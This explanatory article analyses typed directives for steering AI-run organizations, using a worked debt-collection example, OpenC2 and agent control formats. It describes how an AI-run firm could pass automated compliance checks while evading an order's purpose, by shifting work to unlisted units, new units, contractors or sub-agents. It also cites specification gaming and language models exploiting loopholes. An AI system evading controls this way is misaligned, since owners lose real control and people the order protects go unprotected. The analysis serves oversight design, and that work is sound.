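# Literal compliance with typed directives that defeats their purpose

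## Directives with type, scope and duration fields

A typed directive is an order in a fixed, machine-readable format. It has separate fields for the kind of change the sender wants (the type), the units or activities the order covers (the scope) and how long it runs (the duration). Security engineers already send roughly this kind of order to firewalls and other network equipment. In 2026, several authors proposed similar formats for AI agents, which are software systems that take a goal and choose their own steps towards it. Owners or regulators could in principle use typed directives to steer a whole organization that such agents run.

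An organization complies literally with a typed directive when it satisfies every stated field, whether or not this serves the directive's purpose. When literal compliance defeats the purpose, it resembles what AI researchers call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as written without producing the intended outcome. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives typed directives to an AI-run organization. The evidence comes from tests of AI agents in other settings and from analogies with human organizations, and some of the case rests on argument alone.

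### Who gives the order, who receives it and what it contains

The principal is the person or body entitled to direct an organization, such as an owner, a board or a regulator. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions, though people may still own it and sit on its board. For example, a call centre where AI agents decide whom to ring, when, and what to offer is AI-run even if a human director signs the accounts. The definition excludes a company whose employees decide everything and use AI to draft their letters.

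Directives come in four types. A halt stops an activity, and a throttle reduces it to a stated level. A redirect requires the organization to work towards something else, and a reverse requires it to undo something it has already done. Some types fit into a field more easily than others. A halt needs little more than its name. A throttle needs a number and a baseline level of activity against which to measure the reduction. A reverse needs some record of the earlier state. A redirect is the hardest because the sender has to describe a new aim, which is difficult to express as a word from a list.

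The scope field identifies the units, activities or resources the directive covers, individually or as a class ("all outbound calls"). The duration field specifies when the directive starts and ends, using dates, a length of time, or a condition such as "until the review closes".

The type, scope and duration fields describe conduct, so a principal can fill them in correctly without stating the directive's purpose, which is the outcome the principal issued it to bring about. A format can add a field for purpose.

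### Why a principal would want fixed fields

The obvious alternative to typed fields is a plain-language memo, but its weakness is ambiguity. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act on the outside world, gives the example "Handle my travel." This instruction leaves open the spending limit, the acceptable airports, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, and who may see the traveller's identity documents. The survey recommends a separate layer that translates such requests into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and rules for renewal and approval. It describes existing proposals for this layer as early research.

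People seem to tend towards fixed formats on their own when they give AI systems long tasks. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compared how people specify long-running work for human colleagues and for AI. Every participant gave the AI templates or detailed lists of the outputs they wanted. Many also dictated which sources it should consult or set conditions for stopping to discuss progress, and one wanted an updated progress document every 24 hours. The researchers liken these specifications to an executable script, written to minimize ambiguity. The findings show what people ask for but don't establish whether the scripts got them what they wanted.

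The older argument for typed directives is speed. The OpenC2 Forum's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Description Document* (2017) held that standard commands would be "more precise and more quickly actionable" than recommended steps in a text document, which somebody must parse, analyse and interpret before acting. The Forum, a community of cyber-defence specialists, also expected standard commands to make responses more uniform across an enterprise. The speed argument has weakened since 2017, because a language model can now read a memo in seconds, but the uniformity argument has held up better. A hundred agents that each interpret the same memo may arrive at several readings of it, which is less likely with a field that contains the number 50.

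Fixed fields also let a program check compliance without anyone exercising judgement. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes such a design for single agents. The principal signs a machine-readable mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, the permitted values for each, the quotas and the period of validity. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares every call with the mandate, then permits it, denies it or passes it to a human. The constraints are deliberately simple: equality, lists of allowed values, numeric ranges and prefixes. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same mandate and conditions gets the same result, and an auditor can repeat the comparison from the log.

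A mandate permits only the actions it mentions, whereas a directive, such as a throttle order to an organization, leaves everything it does not mention unchanged. Racioppi acknowledges a limitation of mechanical checking that applies to both. The design does not cover misuse that satisfies every constraint, on the ground that constraints bound "authority" and not "judgment". The system was still being built when the paper appeared, and the planned measurements had not been made, so the paper supports little more than the claim that such checks are feasible to design.

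### OpenC2, a working command language for cyber defence

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is the best-developed real example of orders with fixed fields. OASIS, a standards organization, issued the second committee draft of version 2.0 on 15 May 2024. In OpenC2, a managing application sends a command to a device or software, which carries it out and may send back a response.

A command has four main parts. The action and the target are compulsory:

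- The action is a single verb from a list of 20, among them `deny`, `stop`, `set`, `restore` and `delete`.
- The target is the object of the verb: a file, a device, a domain name, a range of network addresses. Each command carries exactly one type of target.
- The arguments, which are optional, say how to perform the action, and include the timing.
- The profile, also optional, identifies the function that should perform it, such as packet filtering or anti-virus. A recipient that does not support the stated profile ignores the command.

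One worked example in the draft is a command to block a single network connection. The action is `deny`, and the target is the connection, which the sender identifies by its protocol and by the addresses and ports at both ends. The arguments are a start time, a duration and a request for an acknowledgement. The profile is the one for a simple type of firewall. The firewall replies with a code that confirms receipt.

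A sender can specify timing with a start time, a stop time and a duration, but may give at most two of them. The recipient works out the third from the equation stop time = start time + duration. The draft also defines what happens in every case where the sender gives fewer than two.

| The sender gives | Start | Stop | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | now | never | infinite |
| start time only | as given | never | infinite |
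| stop time only | now | as given | derived |
| duration only | now | derived | as given |
| any two | given or derived | given or derived | given or derived |

In the first row, a command with no times takes effect immediately and stays in force indefinitely. This is a sensible default for a firewall that blocks a malicious address, since forgetting to lift the block does little harm. But an owner who halted a business unit and left the timing blank would have closed it permanently. The rules define the period when a command is in force, but do not cover what the recipient does before or after it.

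The draft allows a profile to add its own targets and arguments but forbids anyone to add an action. Only two of the four directive types have a reasonable counterpart in the list of actions, and no one can add actions for the other two.

| Directive type | Nearest action in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Halt | `stop`, which halts a system or ends an activity |
| Throttle | none; `set`, which changes a value or configuration, comes nearest |
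| Redirect | none in this sense; the action named `redirect` changes where network traffic flows |
| Reverse | `restore`, which returns a system to a previously known state |

OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2018), an early draft acknowledged to be incomplete, listed 32 actions. They included `pause`, `resume`, `delay` and `throttle`, which adjusted the rate of a process, function or activity. All four were gone by the 2024 draft, although its action numbers still run to 32, with a gap at 25 where `throttle` would be. To slow a process under the 2024 draft, someone could write a profile that adds a rate as a target and then `set` it, but the meaning of the throttle would depend on how that profile defined the rate.

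Responses are as sparse as commands. A recipient returns a numerical status code: 102 if it has accepted the command but not finished, 200 if the command has succeeded, and other codes for errors and refusals. It may add text or results, but 200 alone is a complete response. A 200 means that the command succeeded as written, so a firewall that has blocked the stated address can correctly return 200 while the attacker connects from a different one.

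The only free-text place for a reason in the standard command is `comment`, an optional argument for a human-readable note about the action, which the committee added only in 2022. The earlier omission was deliberate, as the OpenC2 Forum's 2017 description had already left the rationale for a decision to other standards. OASIS's version 1.0 specification of November 2019 confined the language to the last step of the cycle "observe, orient, decide, act". The 2024 draft also assumes that someone has detected the event, decided to act and had good grounds for it.

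The charter of the OASIS committee behind OpenC2 limits its work to command and control in cyber security, so the language was not built for directing organizations. A standing goal is one that the recipient was pursuing before an order came and keeps pursuing under it. A firewall has no such goal, so leaving out the reason for an order does little damage. An AI-run firm very likely does have one, such as a revenue target that it could try to meet by other means after an order restricts it.

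OpenC2's closest equivalent to an order for an organization is the "effects-based" command, which states a desired impact and leaves the means to the recipient. The 2018 OASIS draft put three actions in this category and noted that they require a recipient able to make decisions. Two of them remain in the 2024 list. One of these, `remediate`, tells the recipient to eliminate a vulnerability and so states the intended outcome, whereas a recipient told to "reduce calls by half" is given only a level of activity and has to guess the outcome.

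### Formats for directing AI agents

Work on AI agents in 2026 has produced several structured formats for interrupting or limiting them. Of those found, the Recuse Signal is the closest to a typed directive. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) published it as an open convention. The signal is a single line of text that a server shows to an agent that connects to it or is already working on it. The line opens with one of four directives: `deny` (withdraw), `throttle` (proceed cautiously and at a limited rate), `warn` (advice only) or `halt` (stop in the middle of a task). Parameters such as `reason`, `scope` and `expires` follow. An agent must treat any directive it does not recognize as `deny`.

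The Recuse Signal covers type, scope and duration. It also has a field for a reason, which for a halt comes from a short registry with entries such as "anomaly", "change-freeze" and "budget-exceeded". It falls short in other ways: it goes from a server to a visiting agent rather than from an owner to an organization, nothing enforces it, and none of the listed parameters states a rate for a throttle. When Munirathinam tested the access-time directives on five language models, all since superseded, `throttle` produced no measurable slowing compared with no signal. The missing rate may partly explain this, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

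Other formats resemble one part of a typed directive. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes a structured data object in JSON format called an ExecutionDirective. It sets a region, a time limit, a token budget and a cap on parallel work, and links to a separate record of the intent behind the task. The software that runs the agents may optimize within those limits. If it cannot meet them, it must request a new plan or a policy check instead of improvising. However, the object governs only one execution of one task and cannot be used to tell a business unit to change course.

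*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines six kinds of interruption. One of them, Pause, suspends an agent until a stated condition is met or an optional time limit runs out, so its duration is expressed as a condition.

These efforts share no common standard. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, a working draft for the internet's main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, report that no standardized protocol exists for immediately suspending an agent's task when someone suspects a violation (halt), or for returning to a safe state or undoing a series of its actions afterwards (reverse). Another working draft, *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), covers evidence about the delivery of control instructions to agents.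 It expressly does not define "stop", "suspend", "cancel" and "override", or claim to prove that an instruction had any effect in the physical world.

A principal who wanted to steer an AI-run organization with typed directives today would have to design a format or adapt one intended for something smaller.

### A throttle directive for a debt-collection firm

Suppose an AI-run debt-collection firm makes 12,000 calls a day. AI agents in three units choose whom to call and when: unit A makes 6,000 calls, unit B 4,000 and unit C 2,000. Complaints about the calls have come in. The owners want debtors to get fewer calls while they review the complaints, so they order units A and B throttled to 50% for 30 days. The firm and its format are invented, but the directive might look like this:

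```json
{
  "type": "throttle",
  "percent_of_baseline": 50,
  "scope": ["unit_A", "unit_B"],
  "duration": {"start": "2026-11-02", "days": 30}
}
```

The type is `throttle`, and the percentage belongs to it as an argument belongs to an OpenC2 action. The scope names two units. The duration gives a start and a length, so the recipient can work out that the last day is 1 December. The object does not specify which days to measure the baseline over, so the figures below use each unit's ordinary volume as the baseline.

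If the firm executes the order faithfully, A and B halve their calls and C carries on as before.

| Unit | Ordinary calls a day | Calls a day under faithful execution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 7,000 |

Debtors then get 5,000 fewer calls a day, a cut of about 42% across the firm. Over the 30 days, that is 150,000 fewer calls.

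The owners will want to know whether the firm complied, and fixed fields make it easy to find out. An automatic field check is a program that takes the directive and the firm's call log and compares the two. The type tells it which test to run: for a throttle, whether a count stays at or below the stated share of the baseline. From the scope it learns which rows of the log to count, and from the duration which days. Writing *c*(*u*, *d*) for the calls that unit *u* makes on day *d*, and *b*(*u*) for that unit's baseline, the firm passes if

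*c*(*u*, *d*) ≤ 0.5 × *b*(*u*) for *u* = A and B, and for every *d* from 1 to 30.

That is 60 comparisons, two units on each of 30 days, with ceilings of 3,000 calls for A and 2,000 for B. A few lines of code can run them every night. The comparisons require no interpretation, so the firm's agents cannot dispute the result.

The check uses only the fields and the part of the log that they select. It excludes Unit C's calls and all calls made on 1 November or 2 December. It does not count how often any one debtor's phone rang or how many new complaints arrived. The owners' reason for the order appears nowhere in the object, so the check could not depend on it. If they had issued the order because the phone lines serving A and B were overloaded, with no complaint from any debtor, the directive and the test for complying with it would have been identical.

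## What counts as literal compliance that defeats a purpose

The debt-collection firm could pass all 60 comparisons and still leave debtors no better off. Suppose it halves the calls from units A and B, as the directive requires, and raises unit C from 2,000 calls a day to 7,000. Debtors still get 12,000 calls a day, while the owners see a clean compliance record.

Nobody appears to have published a definition of this failure for typed directives. Four conditions seem to be enough to identify it:

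1. The organization satisfies every field of the directive.
2. The principal stated the purpose, or the organization could have inferred it from the information it had.
3. The purpose fails, wholly or in part.
4. It fails because of how the organization responded to the directive.

The conditions do not require that anyone in the organization intended the result, which is open to dispute.

### What each condition keeps out

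If the definition did not require the firm to satisfy every field, it would also cover open disobedience, inability and misread fields. In a case of open disobedience, unit A keeps making 6,000 calls a day, and the log shows 3,000 too many. In a case of inability, the supplier of unit A's dialling software cannot change the call rate until 9 November, so the firm breaches the directive for seven days without having chosen to. A field would be misread if the firm's agents looked up `unit_A` in an old directory and throttled the email team that used to have that name. An automatic check of the fields against an accurate log would catch all three problems, but not the shift of calls to unit C.

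The condition is about what the firm did, whatever its log contains. A firm that makes 6,000 calls and records 3,000 passes the automatic check, but it has disobeyed the directive and falsified its log.

A case counts only if the organization could have known the purpose, which excludes honest mistakes about what the principal wanted. Suppose the complaints went only to the owners, while the firm's own records held a month of fault reports about overloaded phone lines at A and B. The agents conclude that the owners want to relieve the lines, so they move 5,000 calls a day to unit C, where the lines are free. This defeats the purpose, but the case doesn't count because nobody told the agents the purpose and nothing in their records revealed it. The condition still sets a standard of care. If the firm's own inbox had held 400 complaints and the agents had overlooked them, the case would count.

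If the owners had wanted to relieve the lines, the same move would have been a sensible way to carry out the order. So a rise in activity outside the scope proves little until someone compares it with the purpose. A purpose can also be partly defeated. If unit C took on 2,500 extra calls instead of 5,000, debtors would get 9,500 calls a day, and the owners would still achieve half of the intended cut. Whether that is enough depends on how large a cut they needed.

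The causal condition is the hardest to apply because it requires comparing what happened with two situations that did not happen. In one, the principal never sends the directive. In the other, the organization executes it faithfully, satisfying the fields and otherwise keeping its activity where it would have been without the directive. The firm is at fault only if debtors get more calls than they would have under faithful execution, and only if its own response caused the difference. The table applies this test to three versions of the story, using the number of calls that debtors receive each day from any caller.

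| What happens | Without the directive | Under faithful execution | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm moves 5,000 calls to unit C | 12,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Lenders give the uncalled accounts to a rival agency | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Unit C starts work for a new client, as already planned | 17,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Debtors get 12,000 calls a day in every version, but only the move to unit C meets the four conditions that define the failure. In the version with the rival agency, the firm's clients use their contractual right to take back any account the firm does not call, and the rival makes the missing 5,000 calls. That directive could not have worked however faithfully the firm carried it out. In the version with the new client, unit C had agreed in September to make 5,000 extra calls a day from 2 November. Debtors notice no improvement on October, but without the directive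 they would have had 5,000 more calls a day.

Owners who only compared November with October would see the same result in all three versions and might suspect evasion each time. The log gives the actual figure for the firm's own calls. The other two columns estimate what nobody observed, so a firm accused of evasion can always dispute them.

### How the failure differs from specification gaming

The failure resembles specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block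 over, which was easier than stacking. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles hitting the same blocks and did not finish the race.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A fuller description of stacking would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers easily miss one of these criteria. The omission matters more with better algorithms, because they can find intricate solutions that weaker ones would never reach. The researchers also admit that they have no objective way to distinguish gaming from welcome ingenuity, such as the Go program AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol. The same difficulty arises with directives, as the overloaded phone lines show.

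The main difference is what the agent pursues. In the Lego task, the written reward was the agent's whole objective, and the agent flipped the block because that earned reward. The debt-collection firm gains nothing by halving unit A's calls. It still pursues revenue, and the directive only rules out some ways of earning it.

DeepMind's definition could be stretched to cover this case. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so a standing goal and a directive might together count as one specification. But the distinction between them affects what a correction can achieve. When a reward correctly describes stacking, a more capable agent stacks better. A more capable firm under a correctly written ceiling on calls still pursues the revenue behind those calls, and it has no reason to go further below the ceiling than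 it must.

### The directive as a constraint on a standing goal

The firm's position can be written as a constrained maximization. Let *c* be a plan that sets the number of calls *c*(*u*, *d*) for every unit *u* on every day *d*, and let *G*(*c*) be the profit the plan earns, taking profit as the firm's standing goal. As before, *b*(*u*) is a unit's baseline. The firm then looks for the plan that will

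maximize *G*(*c*), subject to *c*(*u*, *d*) ≤ 0.5 × *b*(*u*) for every unit and day that the directive covers.

The owners' purpose appears neither in *G* nor in the constraint, so it has no influence on which plan the firm selects.

As an invented example, suppose the firm rings the most promising debtors first, so each call brings in less than the one before. After *Q* thousand calls in a day, the next one brings in 3 − *Q*/6 pounds on average. Each call costs £1 to make, so the firm stops at 12,000 calls, where the next one would bring in exactly what it costs.

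Under the throttle, if unit C carries on as before, the firm stops at 7,000 calls. The next call would bring in 3 − 7/6, or about £1.83, because units A and B have left many promising debtors alone. Unit C can ring one of them for £1 plus a handover cost of *s* pounds. The firm gains by expanding unit C until 3 − *Q*/6 = 1 + *s*, which gives *Q* = 12 − 6*s*.

| Cost of handing over an account (*s*) | Unit C's calls a day | Total calls a day |
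|---|---|---|
| £0 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| £0.25 | 5,500 | 10,500 |
| £0.50 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| £0.84 or more | 2,000 | 7,000 |

If handing over an account is free, the directive costs the firm nothing and debtors get no relief. At 50p per account, 2,000 of the 5,000 suppressed calls are made anyway. Above about 83p, the firm doesn't use unit C, and the directive works even if no one in the firm cares about its purpose. An organization that accepts a severe limit without complaint may have found a cheap way to move the work elsewhere.

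The same reasoning explains why the most profitable plan still permitted tends to lie just outside the directive's fields, close to the prohibited plan. A payment is worth the same to the firm whichever unit obtained it and whatever the firm calls the activity, and it is worth nearly as much a day earlier or later. Changing one of these details can therefore take a call outside the directive with little loss of profit, whereas changing the whole business would cost a great deal.

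This argument relies on a model with strong assumptions, namely that the firm looks for the best plan, that unit C has or can get spare capacity, and that a call from one unit can replace a call from another. Another assumption is that the firm's agents give no weight to the owners' wishes beyond what is in the fields. If they do, the purpose becomes part of *G* and the prediction weakens or disappears. How far AI agents behave like maximizers of a standing goal is an empirical question.

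### What happens to things that neither the goal nor the fields mention

The firm's standing goal omits peace for debtors, which the owners also value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed what happens to omitted values in general. In their model, a state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person always prefers more of each to less. An agent receives a fixed objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

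Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization settles at some state, every attribute its objective omits is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase its score, so the optimization would not have settled. They point out that this outcome may still be tolerable for the person if the minimums are high.

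Their stronger theorem gives the conditions under which continued optimization of any incomplete objective pushes the person's utility below any given level. The minimum value of at least one attribute missing from the objective must be low enough, and for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set. The second condition roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Their example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimize only two of the four. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, ending below its starting point whichever two they choose.

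The theorems concern objectives, so applying them to a directive takes a further step. The throttle limits calls from units A and B, but neither the fields nor the standing goal protects debtors from unit C, so under the model we would expect the damage there. The unlimited loss doesn't carry over, because it depends on optimization that continues indefinitely, while the directive lasts 30 days and the firm has a limited number of phone lines. There would also be no trade-off between revenue and debtors' peace if the firm collected more money by calling less often.

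Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the problem. The agent could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that a suitably chosen objective improves only when the person's position improves. This resembles faithful execution, in which unit C carries on as before. They concede that holding attributes constant is difficult to require when there are many of them and some are unknown. The person could also revise the objective regularly to include the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for the person to react. Owners who send directives revise their instructions in a similar way, but an AI-run firm might reroute 5,000 calls in minutes while its owners look at the results once a month.

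Economists reached a related conclusion about employees much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills the tests measured. In the model, a worker divides a single pool of attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying more for a measured task draws attention away from the others.

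Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and the job is worthless if the contractor takes no care. Even a small bonus for punctuality shifts all of the contractor's attention to speed. Among contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best therefore sets the bonus to zero. The fixed wage works because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide that work between speed and care as the homeowner asks.

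A throttle works more like a tax on the measured activity than a bonus for it, so it moves activity from the units the owners count to those they don't, the reverse of what a bonus does. The result depends on the tasks competing with one another. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if doing more of one task makes another easier. Their real-world evidence is also indirect. They cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but doesn't test how attention moves between tasks.

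The paper's result for a case closer to a halt directive is more encouraging. An employer who can't easily limit personal phone calls to 2% of working hours can ban them altogether. In the model, all the time freed by the ban goes into the employer's work rather than other private activities, because that work pays a constant rate and so is always the best use of the next free hour. Owners who throttle units A and B have not provided any such work for the freed capacity. The firm will put that capacity to whatever use ranks next under its standing goal, which may well be more calls from unit C.

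A principal probably can't solve all this by drafting better fields. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts between people, and treats errors in specifying those objectives as "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list reasons why contracts remain incomplete, including mistakes, difficulties of enforcement and the effort of thinking through and writing down every contingency. A longer list of units would close one gap in the throttle directive, but if this argument is right, others would probably remain.

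### Whether the organization has to intend the result

In ordinary speech, exploiting a loophole is deliberate. *Loopholes*, a psychological study by Bridgers and colleagues (2025), treats loopholes as intentional misunderstandings. It tells the story of a Cossack cavalry unit whose officers ordered it to block a march of mill-workers during the Russian revolution of 1917. The riders knew what the officers wanted but followed the order only literally, forming a blockade and then sitting still while the marchers ducked under the horses.

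*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) lists four requirements for this behaviour, taken from the psychologists' work. The agent must represent its own goals, infer the other party's, recognize that the two conflict, and recognize an ambiguity in the instruction. In a workshop paper, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 260 parents, who reported that children start exploiting loopholes at around five or six on average. One child, told to put the tablet down, put it down on the table and kept using it.

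The requirement of ambiguity fits typed directives poorly, because fixed fields can remove ambiguity and still leave a way to defeat the directive's purpose. "Put the tablet down" has two readings, and the child picked the convenient one. A ceiling of 3,000 calls a day for unit A has only one reading. A firm that moves the calls to unit C is using an option the directive left open, not misreading it, deliberately or otherwise.

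The psychological findings suggest when to expect deliberate evasion. Participants in the 2025 study predicted that people would use loopholes most when their goals conflicted with the other party's and refusing would have bad consequences. They also reported more loophole use towards equals and superiors than towards subordinates. An AI-run firm under a throttle is in a comparable position, because its revenue goal conflicts with the order and its owners could punish a refusal. But these findings are about people and don't show how often an AI-run firm would behave this way.

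Whether machines can intend such a thing is disputed. The 2021 paper compared a machine that appears to exploit a loophole to a collapsed bridge, which nobody would call lazy, and the 2025 study repeated the comparison. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) also thought people were probably anthropomorphizing AI systems when they described them this way. The bridge comparison has become harder to defend for language models, since Choi and colleagues found some that correctly predicted what a user meant and still acted on a more convenient reading. Even this finding does not show that an organization of many agents has intentions of its own.

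A definition based on conduct avoids having to settle the matter. NIST, the US standards institute, made a similar choice for a different problem in its November 2025 guidance on AI models that cheat in evaluations. NIST considers whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that the solution was unwelcome, because an unintended solution can spoil the measurement either way. The owners of the debt-collection firm have the same practical interest, since a debtor's phone rings just as often whether or not anyone planned it.

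The hardest case for this approach is a load balancer, which is software that sends incoming work to whichever unit has room for it. Suppose the firm installed one years ago. When the throttle takes effect, accounts pile up at units A and B, and the load balancer passes them to unit C, which expands to 7,000 calls a day. No agent has chosen to evade the order. The load balancer does not represent the owners' goals and cannot recognize a conflict with them, so on the psychologists' account this is not loophole behaviour.

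The case meets the four-condition definition. The firm satisfies the fields, its agents could have learned of the complaints, and the purpose fails. Causation is the doubtful condition, since one could object that the firm executed the directive faithfully by changing the call rates at A and B and leaving everything else running as usual. But faithful execution, as defined above, keeps other activity where it would have been without the directive, and the load balancer's unchanged rule produces a large change in unit C's activity as soon as the directive arrives.

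The firm should answer for the load balancer because it is part of the firm's system, and the firm's agents could have switched it off or capped unit C. If the telephone company owned the load balancer and the firm had no control over it, this would resemble the case of the rival agency. The directive could not have worked, and the firm would not be responsible for its failure.

Counting the load balancer puts an overlooked setting in the same category as a deliberate scheme. Some people will find that unfair, and a regulator deciding on a penalty would have good reason to treat the two differently. But requiring intent would make the failure harder to detect. In an AI-run organization, one agent might set the call rates, another assign the accounts and a third find capacity for unit C, with none of them aware of the combined effect. A principal who had to prove intent might then be unable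 to, because no agent intended the result.

Intent is still worth recording separately, because it affects what happens after a correction. If the owners add unit C to the scope, the load balancer has nowhere left to send the calls, but agents that had moved the calls deliberately would probably look for another outlet. There is also a case between accident and scheme, in which the agents notice on the second day what the load balancer is doing and leave it on.

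## Scope: moving throttled work to units the directive does not list

The throttle on the debt-collection firm names two units, `unit_A` and `unit_B`. The list reflects how the firm was organized when the owners wrote the order, but the firm can reorganize as soon as the next day. Most of the calls that A and B no longer make would still earn money if another unit made them.

### Four ways for the work to leave the list

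The simplest way to move the work is to give it to an existing unit. The agents that assign accounts move the uncalled ones to unit C's queue, and unit C makes more calls to work through them. The log records the extra calls under `unit_C`, in rows the nightly check does not read. The old load balancer would have the same effect.

The firm could also register a unit D on 3 November and give it the accounts. The owners could not have listed a unit that did not exist. If they noticed unit D and added it to the scope, its ceiling of 50% of baseline would be either zero or undefined, because a unit with no history has no baseline.

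Calls moved to a contractor are harder to detect. If the firm pays an outside agency to make them, its own log still shows 7,000 calls a day, just as it would if the firm had followed the directive faithfully. The owners would have to check invoices or ask debtors how often their phones rang. The firm is responsible for this failure because it hired the contractor, unlike the rival agency that its clients might bring in.

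Finally, unit A's agents might start new agents, known as sub-agents, to make calls for them, as AI agents often do to split up a task. If the log records these calls under `unit_A`, they count towards the unit's ceiling of 3,000, and the unit fails the check. If the log lists the sub-agents under their own identifiers, the calls fall outside the scope, even if the sub-agents run the same software on the same accounts.

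### When moving a task pays

Let *v* be the money a displaced task brings in, *k* the ordinary cost of doing it and *s* the extra cost of moving it. The firm gains by moving the task if

*v* − *k* > *s*.

Moving a task is worthwhile only if its value, minus the ordinary cost of doing it, exceeds the cost of moving it. The moving cost includes the handover and, if unit C is already busy, the profit on whatever unit C drops to make room. It also includes any penalty the firm expects for moving the work, multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Owners who look only at the field check are in effect treating that penalty as zero.

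Setting up a new unit has a fixed cost that the firm must recover while the directive lasts. In the invented figures used earlier, the first displaced call is worth about 83p after its ordinary cost of £1, and the value falls steadily to zero at the 5,000th. Together the displaced calls are worth about £2,083 a day, or £62,500 over 30 days. If handing over accounts is free, a unit D is worth setting up for less than £62,500, or less than £6,250 under a three-day throttle.

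A firm with human staff would have to recruit and train callers for a month's work, then dismiss them. An AI-run firm could copy the agents it already has and pay mainly for computing and phone lines. If so, the condition will hold for more tasks, and for directives that last less time, than it does in a human organization. This argument is based on costs, and the difference would vary between firms.

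### Measuring the leak

The leakage ratio is the rise in activity that the directive causes outside its scope, divided by the fall inside it. Units A and B together drop from 10,000 calls a day to 5,000, so the fall inside the scope is 5,000. If unit C goes from 2,000 calls a day to 7,000, the rise outside is also 5,000 and the ratio is 1. If unit C rises only to 5,000, the ratio is 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6.

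| Calls a day | Before | Faithful execution | C rises to 7,000 | C rises to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Unit B | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Unit C | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Leakage ratio | n/a | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Comparisons passed | n/a | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The firm passes the directive's automatic check in all three cases because the check uses only figures from the ratio's denominator. Debtors experience the net cut, which is the fall inside the scope multiplied by one minus the ratio. At a ratio of 0.6, that is 2,000 fewer calls a day, or 60,000 fewer over the 30 days instead of the 150,000 the owners expected.

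The leakage ratio depends on the cost of moving work. In the same invented model, the firm makes 12 − 6*s* thousand calls a day, where *s* is the cost in pounds of handing over an account. Subtracting the 7,000 calls made under faithful execution and dividing by the 5,000 suppressed gives a leakage ratio of 1 − 1.2*s*, with a minimum of zero. The ratio is 1 when handovers are free and 0.6 when they cost about 33p. Each extra 10p lowers the ratio by 0.12, which suggests that owners could reduce leakage by making transfers more expensive, without changing the list.

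The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose unit C's agents lack notes on the debtors they have taken over and need 6,000 calls to collect what A and B collected with 5,000. The ratio is then 1.2, and debtors get 13,000 calls a day, 1,000 more than before the owners tried to protect them. The ratio includes only the part of unit C's increase in calls that the directive caused.

### Export controls on named companies

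Governments have tried to restrict companies by name for decades, and the US Entity List is probably the closest human precedent for a scope field. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers this list of foreign companies and other bodies that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply these bodies with items subject to the US export regulations.

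Until September 2025, BIS applied what it called the "legally distinct" standard (Federal Register, 2025). A branch of a listed company counted as part of that company, even if it traded under another name, but a subsidiary with its own legal identity was covered only if BIS listed it separately. The branch is like a sub-agent logged as `unit_A`, and the subsidiary is like unit C or unit D.

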